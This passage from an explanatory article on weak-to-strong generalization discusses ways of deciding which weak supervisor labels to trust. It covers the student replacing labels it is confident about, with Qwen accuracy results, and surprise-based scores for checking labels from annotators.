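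The researchers also used true labels to decide how many questions to keep in the multiple-choice and mathematics tests. For multiple choice, they kept as many questions as the supervisor had answered correctly, up to 2,000. In practice, a developer would have to estimate this number or set a risk-controlled cutoff with a small checked sample.

The strongest reason to use internal states is that they may reveal repeated errors, as Cho and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA suggested. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not measure repeated errors separately, so it is unclear how many a trust function would catch. A trust function also cannot score labels from people, or from commercial models whose internal states are unavailable.

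### Labels the student does not need

A wrong weak label does the most damage when the student would have answered correctly without it, so in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* the student labels the questions it expects to get right. The researchers first have the student answer questions from another dataset with true labels, then train it to predict which of its answers were correct. When the predicted probability is above 0.8 on a new question, the student's own answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise, nine-tenths of the new label comes from the weak label and one-tenth from the labels of similar questions.

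When Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B on yes/no questions, this raised the student's accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% on SciQ, from 80.9% to 83.4% on BoolQ, a reading test, and from 81.4% to 83.9% on CosmosQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Without the estimate of what the student knows, the scores were 89.9%, 82.3% and 81.4%. Part of the gain may come from the extra true labels. A variant called MTL, presumably multi-task training on both datasets without replacing any weak labels, scored 90.0%, 82.6% and 82.3%.

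The supervisor's entropy contains no information about the student, so it can't be used to identify which labels are unnecessary. This method supplies that information, but it requires true labels from a related task and a student whose confidence reliably indicates whether its answers are correct. If the student is confident in a wrong answer, it trains on that answer even when the weak label was right.

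### Labels from someone else

So far, the label and the score have mostly come from the same supervisor. But sometimes a developer has labels from annotators or an old database and cannot query the source again. A separate model can answer the same questions, but the entropy of its answers doesn't depend on the existing labels. If the model gives an image a 95% probability of showing a cat and 5% of showing a dog, the entropy is 0.20 whether the annotator wrote "cat" or "dog", so an entropy filter would treat both labels as equally reliable.

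The score has to compare the given label with the model's prediction. The simplest score is the label's surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that label. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, the surprise is 0.05 for the label "cat" and 3.00 for "dog", so a cutoff of 1 would keep the first label and discard the second. Another option is to subtract the probability of the most likely alternative from that of the given label, which gives 0.9 for "cat" and −0.9 for "dog".

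These scores require a second model that knows something about the task and makes different mistakes from the annotators. If it shares a misconception with them, the wrong label has low surprise and the correct one looks like an error. The model also should not have been trained on the labels it is checking, because it may have memorised them. A developer without another source of labels can split the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others. This prevents memorisation of individual labels, but an error that appears in every part will still have low surprise.
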